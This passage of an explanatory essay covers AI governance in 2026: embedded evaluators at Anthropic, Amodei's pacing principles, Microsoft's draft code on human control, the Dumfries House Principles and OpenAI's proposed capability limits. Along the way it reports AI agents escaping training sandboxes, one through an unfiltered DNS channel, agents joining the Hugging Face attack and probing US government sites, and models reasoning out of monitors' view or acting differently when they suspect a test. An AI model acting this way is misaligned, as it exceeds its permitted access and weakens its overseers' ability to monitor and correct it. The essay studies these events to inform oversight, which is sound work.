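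Anthropic's arrangements already meet some of these conditions, but Accenture's role conflicts with one of them. The Forum wants evaluators to have no other significant business with the company they assess. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on a larger scale than any other customer. Anthropic also pays for the evaluation work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build this capacity. Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that the money should come from a common pool or from government, but neither source exists yet. A month later, it wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR comes closer to this standard because it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 without payment.

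### What bank supervisors have that METR lacks

Amodei cites banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Supervisors who are there all the time can watch decisions being made instead of reconstructing them afterwards from documents the bank has chosen. METR's six people at Anthropic have the same advantage.

Embedded evaluators lack the legal position of bank supervisors, whom a bank must admit and cannot send away, and whose agency can impose heavy penalties. Anthropic invited METR and can withdraw the invitation. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, is too close to the industry and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a scholar of technology and politics, prefers to compare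 embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks such ties would probably disqualify an accountant from an audit. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, and Karpf argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. Karpf adds that if evaluators earn as much as Anthropic's staff, the money is likely to come from Anthropic's investors.

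*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds large gaps in AEF-1, the Forum's standard for such conflicts. The standard's employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers, and the standard cannot deal with an evaluator's fear of not being invited back. Embedding evaluators at a developer may strengthen that fear, because an organisation with desks, equipment and inside knowledge there has more to lose than one that tests a model from outside.

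In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR reviewed the argument and published its disagreement, writing in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic gave METR deeper access eight months later, so the criticism evidently did not end the relationship. This one case does not rule out gentler judgments elsewhere, but it is hard to reconcile with Gyges's suggestion that embedding METR looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The objection about authority is stronger, because METR could tell the public that Anthropic's reasoning was inadequate but could not make Anthropic do anything about it.

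Bank supervisors also have established measures, such as a bank's capital and its bad loans. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, warns that AI evaluators lack such measures. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" safety is premature. Companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to prove or disprove, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training has taught the model to do well on those tests. If Cotra is right, even a supervisor with full legal powers would have trouble measuring safety.

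Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a partial remedy. The developer makes specific claims about safety, and the evaluators try to verify or refute each one. Apollo is about to try this at OpenAI with four claims, one of which is that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. That claim is narrow enough for evaluators to search the records for a counterexample, but if they find none, they may have looked in the wrong places.

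### Five principles for a law

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), moves from voluntary promises to legislation and proposes five elements that any effective law should contain.

| Principle | What a law would require | What Anthropic has done voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developers assess the risks of the models they sell | Publishes risk reports and lets METR review them |
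| Testing and auditing | Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models | Gives outside organisations models to test before release |
| Embedded evaluators | Developers give independent assessors employee-like access | Has admitted a METR team and works with Accenture and SecureBio |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Waits 14 days, as an experiment |
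| Pacing | Developers may not train or deploy models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match | Has delayed its next model by at least six weeks |

It is easy to check whether a company has published a risk assessment, but much harder to check whether the assessment is good. Anthropic's February report would have satisfied a simple duty to publish, even though METR found its reasoning inadequate. The law would therefore need to give somebody the power to reject a poor assessment.

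The second principle could supply that power. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wants "rigorous, mandatory testing". Licensing would let a government decide who is qualified to test, a choice that Anthropic now makes for itself. Regulators could then compare results across companies if the tests were repeatable. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face considers repeatability as important as access. It would still be a problem that models increasingly suspect when they are being tested. This is one reason to combine the tests with the third principle, since embedded evaluators can also look at what models do in ordinary internal work. A regulator could check the evaluators' access fairly directly by asking them what they had requested and what the company had refused.

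### A waiting period for models that build models

Under the voluntary version of the fourth principle, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research intended to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026) quotes this commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The legal waiting period is 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) cites in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

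An invented example shows how a waiting period limits recursive self-improvement. Suppose a company needs 90 days to develop its next model, and each new model halves the development time for the one after it. The company would finish six models in about 177 days, the last of them in less than three. If it has to wait 14 days before each new round of development, the six models take up to 261 days. A 60-day wait raises that maximum to 537 days, and a 90-day wait raises it to 717. Even a 14-day wait keeps the interval between models from shrinking to almost nothing, but only the longer waits give people months to study each model before it helps build another.

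These figures are upper limits because the rule applies only to the newest model. Anthropic's staff and older models can continue the same research during the wait, so the company loses only the extra help the newest model would have given.

A law would have to define when training ends, since developers often keep adjusting a model after its main training. It would also have to define which models advance the frontier and which research counts. Work on a better coding agent clearly improves capabilities, but a technique that makes models follow instructions more reliably may improve both safety and capability. Records of who used a model inside the company, and for what, would provide most of the evidence. Embedded evaluators could inspect these records without making them public, so the fourth principle depends heavily on the third.

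Häggström, a mathematician, finds the 14-day offer almost absurdly small. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, the waits would total 84 days. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate, and that the only safe course is to stop the car. Amodei rejects stopping as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes careful developers can build it safely. He describes the 14 days as a first small step. Nobody has shown that 60 or 90 days would be enough either, but a wait of that length would at least give evaluators time for some of the slower laboratory studies, which have not kept up with Anthropic's releases.

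### Six weeks, and who decides on more

For the fifth principle, Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November until at least January. Amodei said publicly that no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), which quotes Amodei describing a six-week delay as "very substantial".

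A six-week delay is a real setback for a company in a close race. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every four months, as METR has found, it grows by about 27 per cent in six weeks. But the delay is short compared with the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September, since it would take almost nine such delays to gain a single year. Outsiders also cannot easily tell a safety delay from an ordinary change of schedule, though evaluators who had seen the original training plan could.

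If it became law, the fifth principle would restore the pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, and it would bind competitors too. But it would not make it easier to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Ambiguous test results would then favour release if the government had to prove that a model had crossed a threshold, but would block it, perhaps for no good reason, if the developer had to prove that the model was below the threshold. Amodei wants the US government to be able to halt frontier development temporarily, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. This power would allow time for the slower tests to finish, but it would also give officials great influence over which company releases its model first.

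### Should a leading company set the pace?

Karpf objects to the source of these proposals as much as to their content. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but thinks Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf also thinks that Anthropic is winning the race it complains about, and that its proposals all benefit the company and will last only until they get in its way. He would rather see existing authorities such as the Federal Trade Commission hold AI companies responsible for the harm their products cause.

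The February change to the Responsible Scaling Policy is good evidence for Karpf's prediction about promises that become inconvenient. His charge that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is now less well supported. It fits the voluntary steps of September, but not Amodei's requests in November for government testing and a law that could block his own models. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him as wanting states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and as opposing any rule that would protect a company from liability merely because it complied with AI legislation. A company that wanted light regulation for itself would have little reason to ask for either. But until a legislature acts, Anthropic decides how long its delays last and who may inspect them.

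Anthropic could gain commercially in several ways. Rules modelled on its existing practices would cost it less than competitors starting from nothing. A general slowdown would also tend to preserve companies' relative positions, and a reputation for caution may attract staff, customers and investors. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its listing on 19 November, the largest on record, and announced the delay eleven days later. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that its shares rose on the news, by about 8 per cent to $98.85 in early trading. They had fallen below the offer price of $83 the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence of whether investors value caution in general.

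Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the company sometimes does the right thing when it is against its own interests and sometimes does not.

A safety measure can still be useful if it benefits the company commercially. If caution is profitable, the first of the two dilemmas described earlier becomes easier, and a company has a reason to keep its promise after public attention fades. But a company may prefer the measures that most improve its reputation for the least sacrifice. Going fourteen days without a new model's help on capability research is a small sacrifice. Letting METR publish a finding that a risk report was inadequate is less comfortable for the company, and is better evidence of good faith.

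### The race to the top

Amodei's broader defence is an idea he calls the "race to the top". Commercial competition pushes companies to cut corners, but he thinks a responsible company can make it push them to be more careful. Other companies can use the safety techniques it publishes, and they want to match the responsible practices it becomes known for. When new employees tell him they chose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

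Amodei admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that a company that stays in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as well as towards better safety practices. He also considers Anthropic's idea of the "top" far too low, because even if every company reached it, they would still be building dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. Since Amodei concedes that the strategy works to some extent from second place, Anthropic could set an example without being first.

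They disagree because they judge the danger of the systems differently. Amodei believes careful work can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's models, but doubts that good operations and moderate caution will be enough for much more powerful ones. If he is right, the improvement Anthropic inspires in others has to be weighed against how much its own progress shortens the time to prepare, and nobody has measured either.

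Embedded evaluators are a first test of whether good practices spread. On the day of the September essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that evaluators with employee-like access were a great idea and promised that OpenAI "will do the same" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). On 16 November, just over nine weeks later, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

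Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but finds the terms fall short of Altman's promise. The evaluators get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. METR's first alignment assessment covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, though METR sets its own priorities within it. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

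OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The limit on using conversations is serious because the most important failure before the Hugging Face attack was that one team did not know what another had seen, and evaluators would probably learn of such a failure by talking to employees.

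OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which it had signed in the meantime, and did not mention Altman's promise. It is therefore unclear how much Anthropic's example contributed and how much the government did. Competition for recruits and customers may also affect whether companies adopt a practice more than it affects the terms they set. A job applicant can easily find out whether a company has embedded evaluators, but few applicants will read the rules on what those evaluators may publish.

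## Microsoft's draft code of conduct and rules for human control

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay, Microsoft AI released the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 15,000-word draft of rules for how the MAI models, which Microsoft trains itself, should behave. Its central aim is to keep people in control of AI, even if that somewhat limits what the AI can do.

Microsoft had taken this position before the summer's incidents. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company would put human control ahead of maximum capability. In Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, its head, Mustafa Suleyman, rejected "narratives about a race to AGI". According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the draft took five to six months to write, so work began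 before the attack on Hugging Face, which Suleyman now calls a warning shot.

*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes the draft's chain of command. The code ranks first, followed by the policies of operators, the organisations that build products on the models, and then the preferences of users. Under the draft, a model must never resist interruption, override, correction or shutdown. It must not obscure the record of its actions or hide information from human auditors. When it works on its own, it needs an agreed stopping condition, and once that condition is met it may not continue or restart until someone authorises it again.

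A model must also fail at a task if success would meaningfully violate the code. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Joins AI Firms Calling for Caution With Cutting-Edge Models* (2026) connects this rule with the Hugging Face attack. Under Microsoft's rule, an agent given an impossible task should report that it could not do it. The drawback for customers is that a model may leave a job unfinished while working as Microsoft intended. Hennis advises companies to tell their service desks about this before users complain.

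Microsoft promises to build something useful and safe "even if that means compromising on ultimate generality, autonomy or capability". Keeping that promise requires fairly little sacrifice at the moment. Until last year, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI prevented it from building powerful general-purpose models of its own, and Suleyman hopes to release state-of-the-art ones by 2027. The promise will matter more once Microsoft has a leading model and is losing customers to a rival's less restrained agent.

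Microsoft does not yet use the draft to train its models. Woollacott (2026) explains in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the company asked for public comments over six weeks and plans to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026, which will guide its models from 2027. Even then, the code will not cover other developers' models that Microsoft uses or hosts. For example, it applies to Microsoft's own MAI-Code-1.1-Flash but not to the whole of GitHub Copilot, the programming tool that includes that model. A customer would have to ask which model was behind a particular feature to find out whether the code applied.

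### One agent, four kinds of control

People use "human control" to mean at least four things: approving an action beforehand, supervising it while it happens, stopping or reversing it, and setting the limits within which a system works. Suppose a company has an agent update the bank details of 400 suppliers using emails that appear to come from them, and one email is from a fraudster trying to redirect a supplier's payments.

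If approval is required, the agent shows an employee each old and new account number and waits for a yes. The employee can catch the fraud by phoning the supplier on a number already on file. But even at 30 seconds each, 400 checks take more than three hours, and an employee who is tired of clicking may approve the rest together. Under Microsoft's draft, a model should bring "durable operations", which would presumably include changing bank details, to people's attention before running them. That gives someone a chance to object but doesn't require the model to wait for consent.

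With supervision, the agent makes the changes while the employee watches. If it makes one change a second, it finishes all 400 in under seven minutes, and the employee has checked 13 of them by then. Supervision at this speed needs software that picks out suspicious changes, such as a new account in a different country. It also needs an accurate record of what the agent did, which is why the rule against obscuring that record matters. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft also bars models from hiding their reasoning. This rule may not keep the reasoning readable, because newer models can solve hard problems without writing anything down, and a model that does so isn't deliberately hiding its reasoning.

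In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or fall under someone else's influence, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026). He emphasised that an authorised person should always be able to stop it in the middle of a task. If the employee stops the payments agent halfway, 200 suppliers have new details and 200 have old ones. The company can restore the old details if it kept a copy, but it may not recover money already sent to the fraudster.

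Setting limits depends less on anyone's attention at the time. The company can give the agent a login that lets it propose changes but not make them, or have its payment system hold money for two days when a supplier's account is new. Microsoft's draft includes an expectation of minimum privilege, meaning that a model should have no more access than its work requires. Nadella's comparison with insiders supports limits as well as stopping, since many companies already prevent the employee who changes a supplier's bank details from also releasing the payment. A limit built into the payment system still works when the agent misunderstands its instructions, whereas a written limit works only if the agent obeys it. Built-in limits can fail too, as the July agents showed by getting out of their sandboxes. (OpenAI has proposed a much broader limit, on how far AI may exceed people.)

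These kinds of control can partly substitute for one another. A two-day hold on payments gives a slow supervisor time to catch up, so a late stop is still useful. But a company that has only a stop button relies on someone noticing fraud in the first few minutes.

### Do people notice the mistakes?

Experiments with doctors suggest that people often miss a computer's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate breast X-rays on a standard scale with advice that they believed came from an AI system. The advice was right for the first 10 images, which served as training, and deliberately wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time when the advice was right, but only 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figure fell from 82 to 46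 per cent.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent trial, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult correct advice from a version of ChatGPT, and the others could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Average scores were 85 per cent with the correct advice and 73 per cent with the flawed advice. All the doctors had already taken a course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

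Both studies are small, and the researchers added far more errors than a good system would make, so the results may look better or worse than they would in ordinary work. Frequent errors may put people on their guard, while someone who has approved a thousand correct changes is likely to pay less attention to the next one. Reading an X-ray also takes judgment, whereas a phone call can settle whether a supplier has really changed banks. Approval is therefore most useful when the approver has a separate way to find the right answer and the time to use it, and an employee who sees only the agent's own summary of the fraudulent email has neither.

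People who use agents often seem to stop approving each action as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They had partly replaced approving actions with watching and interrupting. This may be a sensible use of their time, but the figures do not measure how many serious mistakes they missed. Microsoft's rule that a model must accept interruption does not help with missed mistakes, because somebody has to notice a mistake before they can interrupt.

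### The rules of three developers

Anthropic already uses a constitution to shape how its Claude models behave, and OpenAI uses a document called the Model Spec to do the same for its models. Microsoft's code of conduct is still a draft. The table compares it with the January 2026 constitution and the December 2025 Model Spec.

| | Microsoft's draft code | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
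|---|---|---|---|
| Correction and shutdown | The model never resists | Claude may object, but may not resist through deception, sabotage or escape | The model must not pursue self-preservation or try to evade shutdown |
| Whom the model obeys | The code, then operators, then users | Generally Anthropic, then operators, then users | OpenAI's rules, then developers, then users |
| Refusal | The model fails the task if success would violate the code | Claude may refuse on ethical grounds, even if the request comes from Anthropic | The model refuses what higher-ranking rules forbid |
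| When work without supervision ends | At an agreed stopping condition, unless someone renews permission | Largely left to Claude's judgment | At a set time, unless the user renews permission |
| Instructions found in emails, files and websites | No authority by default | Claude treats them as information | No authority by default |
| Consciousness | Microsoft asserts that its AI is "not conscious" | Anthropic is "deeply uncertain" about Claude's moral status | The model should not make confident claims either way |

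The three companies agree on most of what the payments agent should do. It should not obey an instruction merely because it appears in a supplier's email. It should put the company's policies above an individual employee's wishes, and it should stop when an authorised person tells it to. Claims Journal reports that Microsoft appears to go further than its two rivals in treating resistance to human control as unacceptable. The gap is small in practice, since Anthropic asks Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight over its own ethical judgment, because training may have given Claude mistaken values without anyone noticing.

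Microsoft's draft and Anthropic's approach conflict most clearly over refusal. Suppose the finance director tells the agent to delay payments to small suppliers for as long as the law permits, and the agent predicts that some of them will go bankrupt. Anthropic lets Claude decline, much as a conscientious objector would, if it considers the order seriously wrong. Under Microsoft's draft, the operator's policy applies unless the order violates the code.

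A model with some ethical judgment of its own may refuse to help a company, including its developer, do something terrible that nobody thought to prohibit. But its judgment may be wrong, and customers and auditors will find the model harder to predict. Strict rules are easier to check, but they give great power to whoever writes them. Anthropic tries to get some of the benefits of both by letting Claude refuse to take part while forbidding it to resist correction. An agent that declines to delay the payments can do only limited damage, because the director can have an employee delay them instead, but one that secretly paid the suppliers would have taken the decision away from people.

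A ban on resisting correction also has to specify who may do the correcting. Anthropic says that if someone steals Claude's weights, Claude should stop helping but still not lie, sabotage anything, escape, or fight a shutdown. This gives up a possible defence against the thief, but the rule is simpler because the model never has to decide whether the person shutting it down has the right to.

Microsoft and Anthropic both want their models to accept shutdown, even though they disagree about AI consciousness. Microsoft rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights, while Anthropic takes the possibility seriously. This disagreement could affect control more later, because a company that came to believe its models had interests might hesitate to delete or retrain one, even if the model did not object.

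These rules still fall short of a shared safety standard. For instance, Microsoft and OpenAI both want an agent's permission to expire, but OpenAI requires a time limit, while Microsoft refers to an agreed stopping condition, which may not be a time. A company that replaced one agent with another would have to check again what makes the new one stop.

### The Dumfries House Principles

In early December, several of the same companies did sign a common text, the ten Dumfries House Principles. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the signatories. Negotiations had begun about two months earlier, after King Charles III invited people from the industry and elsewhere to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that organises conferences on British-American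 relations, drafted the text.

The signatories commit to making their models "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to always keeping people in control of them. Other principles cover prudence, fairness, human dignity and the environment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the commitment to human control and warned against building AI as an "unaccountable, fully autonomous, or conscious entity".

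LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone, and they are much less specific than Microsoft's draft. A company could claim to keep people in control because an employee approves each payment, because someone can switch the agent off, or because a manager once set its spending limit. These arrangements give very different protection against the fraudulent email. Still, the principles show that five competitors, including the leading supplier of AI chips, are willing to publicly accept the same general aim, which may make it harder for any of them to oppose a more exact rule later.

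### Testing a written rule

An obvious objection to all these documents is that a model may not follow them, and the July attack is strong evidence for this. OpenAI's Model Spec already required models to stay within an agreed scope. Before joining in, many of the agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised, so the problem was not an unclear rule. Anthropic's constitution likewise did not prevent Claude Mythos 5's attacks during the AISI test.

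Microsoft describes its draft code as a "north star" and not a guarantee of how its models perform today. Hennis recommends that customers treat the code as evidence of what Microsoft intends, and not as a control. The code does not change customers' legal duties, including those to oversee AI systems under the European Union's AI Act.

A written rule gives auditors something to test. If an agent breaks it, auditors can count a violation, whereas without the rule the developer could describe the same action as surprising behaviour that it will look into. This works for rules about specific behaviour. An auditor can check whether an agent restarted without permission or deleted part of its record, but would struggle to measure whether it respected human dignity.

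To test the rule on interruption, an auditor could give the payments agent a copy of the company's records, send a stop command at a random moment, and count any changes made afterwards. If the agent stopped correctly in all 300 trials, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about 1 per cent of the time. That would be reassuring for an office with one agent, but a bank that interrupted agents 10,000 times a year could still see close to 100 failures. It would take about 3,000 trials without a failure to bring that figure down to 10.

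The calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in real use as in the test, which is doubtful for models that often suspect they are being tested. Auditors could reduce this problem by also examining real interruptions in the company's logs. But a rule that forbids a model to hide information from auditors does not require a developer or its customers to give them access to those logs.

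Written rules probably also affect behaviour. OpenAI's model behaved much better when the company reran the July test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, though the software may explain part of the improvement. To separate the effect of rules from that of software, Microsoft could run the same stop test on its current models before it starts using the revised code in training, then repeat the test on the 2027 models with the same software and access, and publish both results.

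## OpenAI's proposal for shared capability thresholds

On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI proposed that all frontier developers accept common limits on how capable their systems may become. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, set out two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is that superintelligence should exceed people only up to a limit, which could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The second is that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future to get it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes them calling this "a commitment every frontier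 lab should be willing to make".

The second principle resembles the safety frameworks that companies have published since 2023, except that competing companies would share the same thresholds instead of each choosing its own. The first principle goes further because it would stop even a developer whose safeguards all worked.

### Aligned but out of reach

Altman and Brockman worry about AI systems that do what their developers intend, as well as the misaligned systems that many arguments for slowing AI down are about. In *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Faisal (2026) quotes their warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

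EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that Altman told the New York Times on 18 November that control could pass to AI by accident as well as by design. Suppose a perfectly aligned system runs a national power grid and asks the engineers to approve closing three power stations. Its reasons involve thousands of interactions that no engineer could follow in a year. The engineers can refuse, but they cannot tell whether refusing would prevent a mistake or cause a blackout. Once the system has been right a hundred times, they will probably approve whatever it asks. It has never resisted them and they can still switch it off, but they have no way of knowing when they should.

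The engineers in this example get a well-run grid, but their dependence on the AI differs from people's usual dependence on experts whose work they cannot check. A patient who doubts one doctor can ask another, while a second opinion on the grid could come only from another AI. The engineers also cannot confirm that the system is aligned, because a system with a flaw that appears only in its next decision could have made the same hundred good decisions before it. A limit on capability is therefore useful mainly as insurance against being wrong about alignment, and it is more useful when alignment is harder to verify.

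In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers defence against other AI systems the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. If only some developers accept a limit, the systems that protect computer networks may end up weaker than the ones attacking them. Pachocki still thinks this argument must not become an excuse for recklessness.

It is also unclear whose abilities the limit refers to. A system might far exceed any single engineer and still fall short of five hundred engineers with good software. Letting the limit rise with human ability adds to the problem, because much of the improvement in that ability will come from AI tools. Engineers who can follow the grid system's reasons only with a second AI's help are in one sense more capable, but they also depend more on AI. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence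 should exceed human intelligence.

### Why monitoring comes first

Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Pachocki had explained much of the reasoning in September. Developers train a model to behave well in the situations they can think of and hope it also behaves well in others. No satisfactory theory predicts when this works, so they have to watch what the model does. Pachocki therefore considers the ability to check alignment techniques arguably more important than the techniques themselves. A developer that cannot see what its model does would struggle to prove that any other safeguard is sufficient.

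OpenAI has monitored its models mainly by reading their chain of thought. Pachocki and AISI both report that this is becoming less dependable, and that models are getting better at controlling what they write and at reasoning without writing it out. Pachocki adds that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and that developers have to supervise many of those messages in training. He expects limited confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress.

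### The September pause

OpenAI cites its own experience to support its case for common standards. On 25 September it announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its newest models, and any use of them with tools. ChatGPT and the customer API kept running, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

The immediate cause was an incident on 20 September, when an agent working on a search task escaped from its training sandbox. It used the search tool it had been given, then tried and failed to reach a search engine directly. The sandbox did not properly filter DNS requests, the look-ups that turn website names into network addresses, and the agent used this gap to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and it reached human reviewers three minutes later. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones, but decided to abandon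 the training run and start a new one with more alignment measures because the agent had escaped even though training already penalised escapes. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that the security upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack were not enough.

Hours before announcing the pause, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that agents found developer keys for Department of Education data in one case, and in another took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The agents do not appear to have disclosed anything secret.

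OpenAI said it would end the pause "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it set no date. It expected to have to pause again. This was its second pause in three months. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI moved resources to safety work during the first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the first pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy.

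Altman and Brockman say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", which they do not quantify, and that OpenAI has to make such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow equivalent standards. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even a few weeks could matter. However, OpenAI was short of computing power. Two weeks before the pause, it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company in that position may be able to use some of the idle training chips to serve customers, and would then lose less than usual by pausing.

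Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would keep cautious developers from being left behind. This makes their situation sound like the stag hunt (the second payoff table), in which a company waits if it is confident that its rival will too. But a company in the prisoner's dilemma (the first table) could make the same public argument and then break the agreement.

OpenAI's pause in September is better evidence, though it doesn't fit either table very well, because the company paused without any assurance about its rivals. In the first table that is never worthwhile, and in the second it is worthwhile only if the company thinks its rivals will probably wait too. OpenAI probably paused because it feared the consequences of another escape for itself. If carrying on brings an expected loss of more than one point, pausing is the better choice in both tables, whatever the rival does. If that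 was the reason, the pause doesn't show whether OpenAI would also hold back a very capable model that behaved well in every test. Most of the danger from such a model would fall on the public, and OpenAI would be much more tempted to release it.

OpenAI's rivals may have been more careful than OpenAI could tell. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic, after its own incidents, moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and suspended non-essential training. These measures are similar to OpenAI's but not equivalent, and the two companies had no common rule to compare them against.

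The September incident also suggests that a first threshold based only on monitorability would be too narrow. OpenAI's monitors noticed the escape quickly, so people could still see what the agent was doing, but the sandbox and the training failed. A company could have passed the monitoring test and kept training a model that repeatedly broke out of its sandbox.

### How perplexity works

Altman and Brockman suggest comparing models' capabilities by perplexity, which they call OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki (2026) had argued for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki argues that most of the seemingly separate techniques in modern AI draw on the intelligence produced by one much simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. Progress in prediction should therefore reveal a lot about progress in AI.

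Language models predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a long text, the tester takes the natural logarithm of each probability, averages the logarithms and reverses the sign. The result is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. Perplexity is the exponential of that number:

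perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

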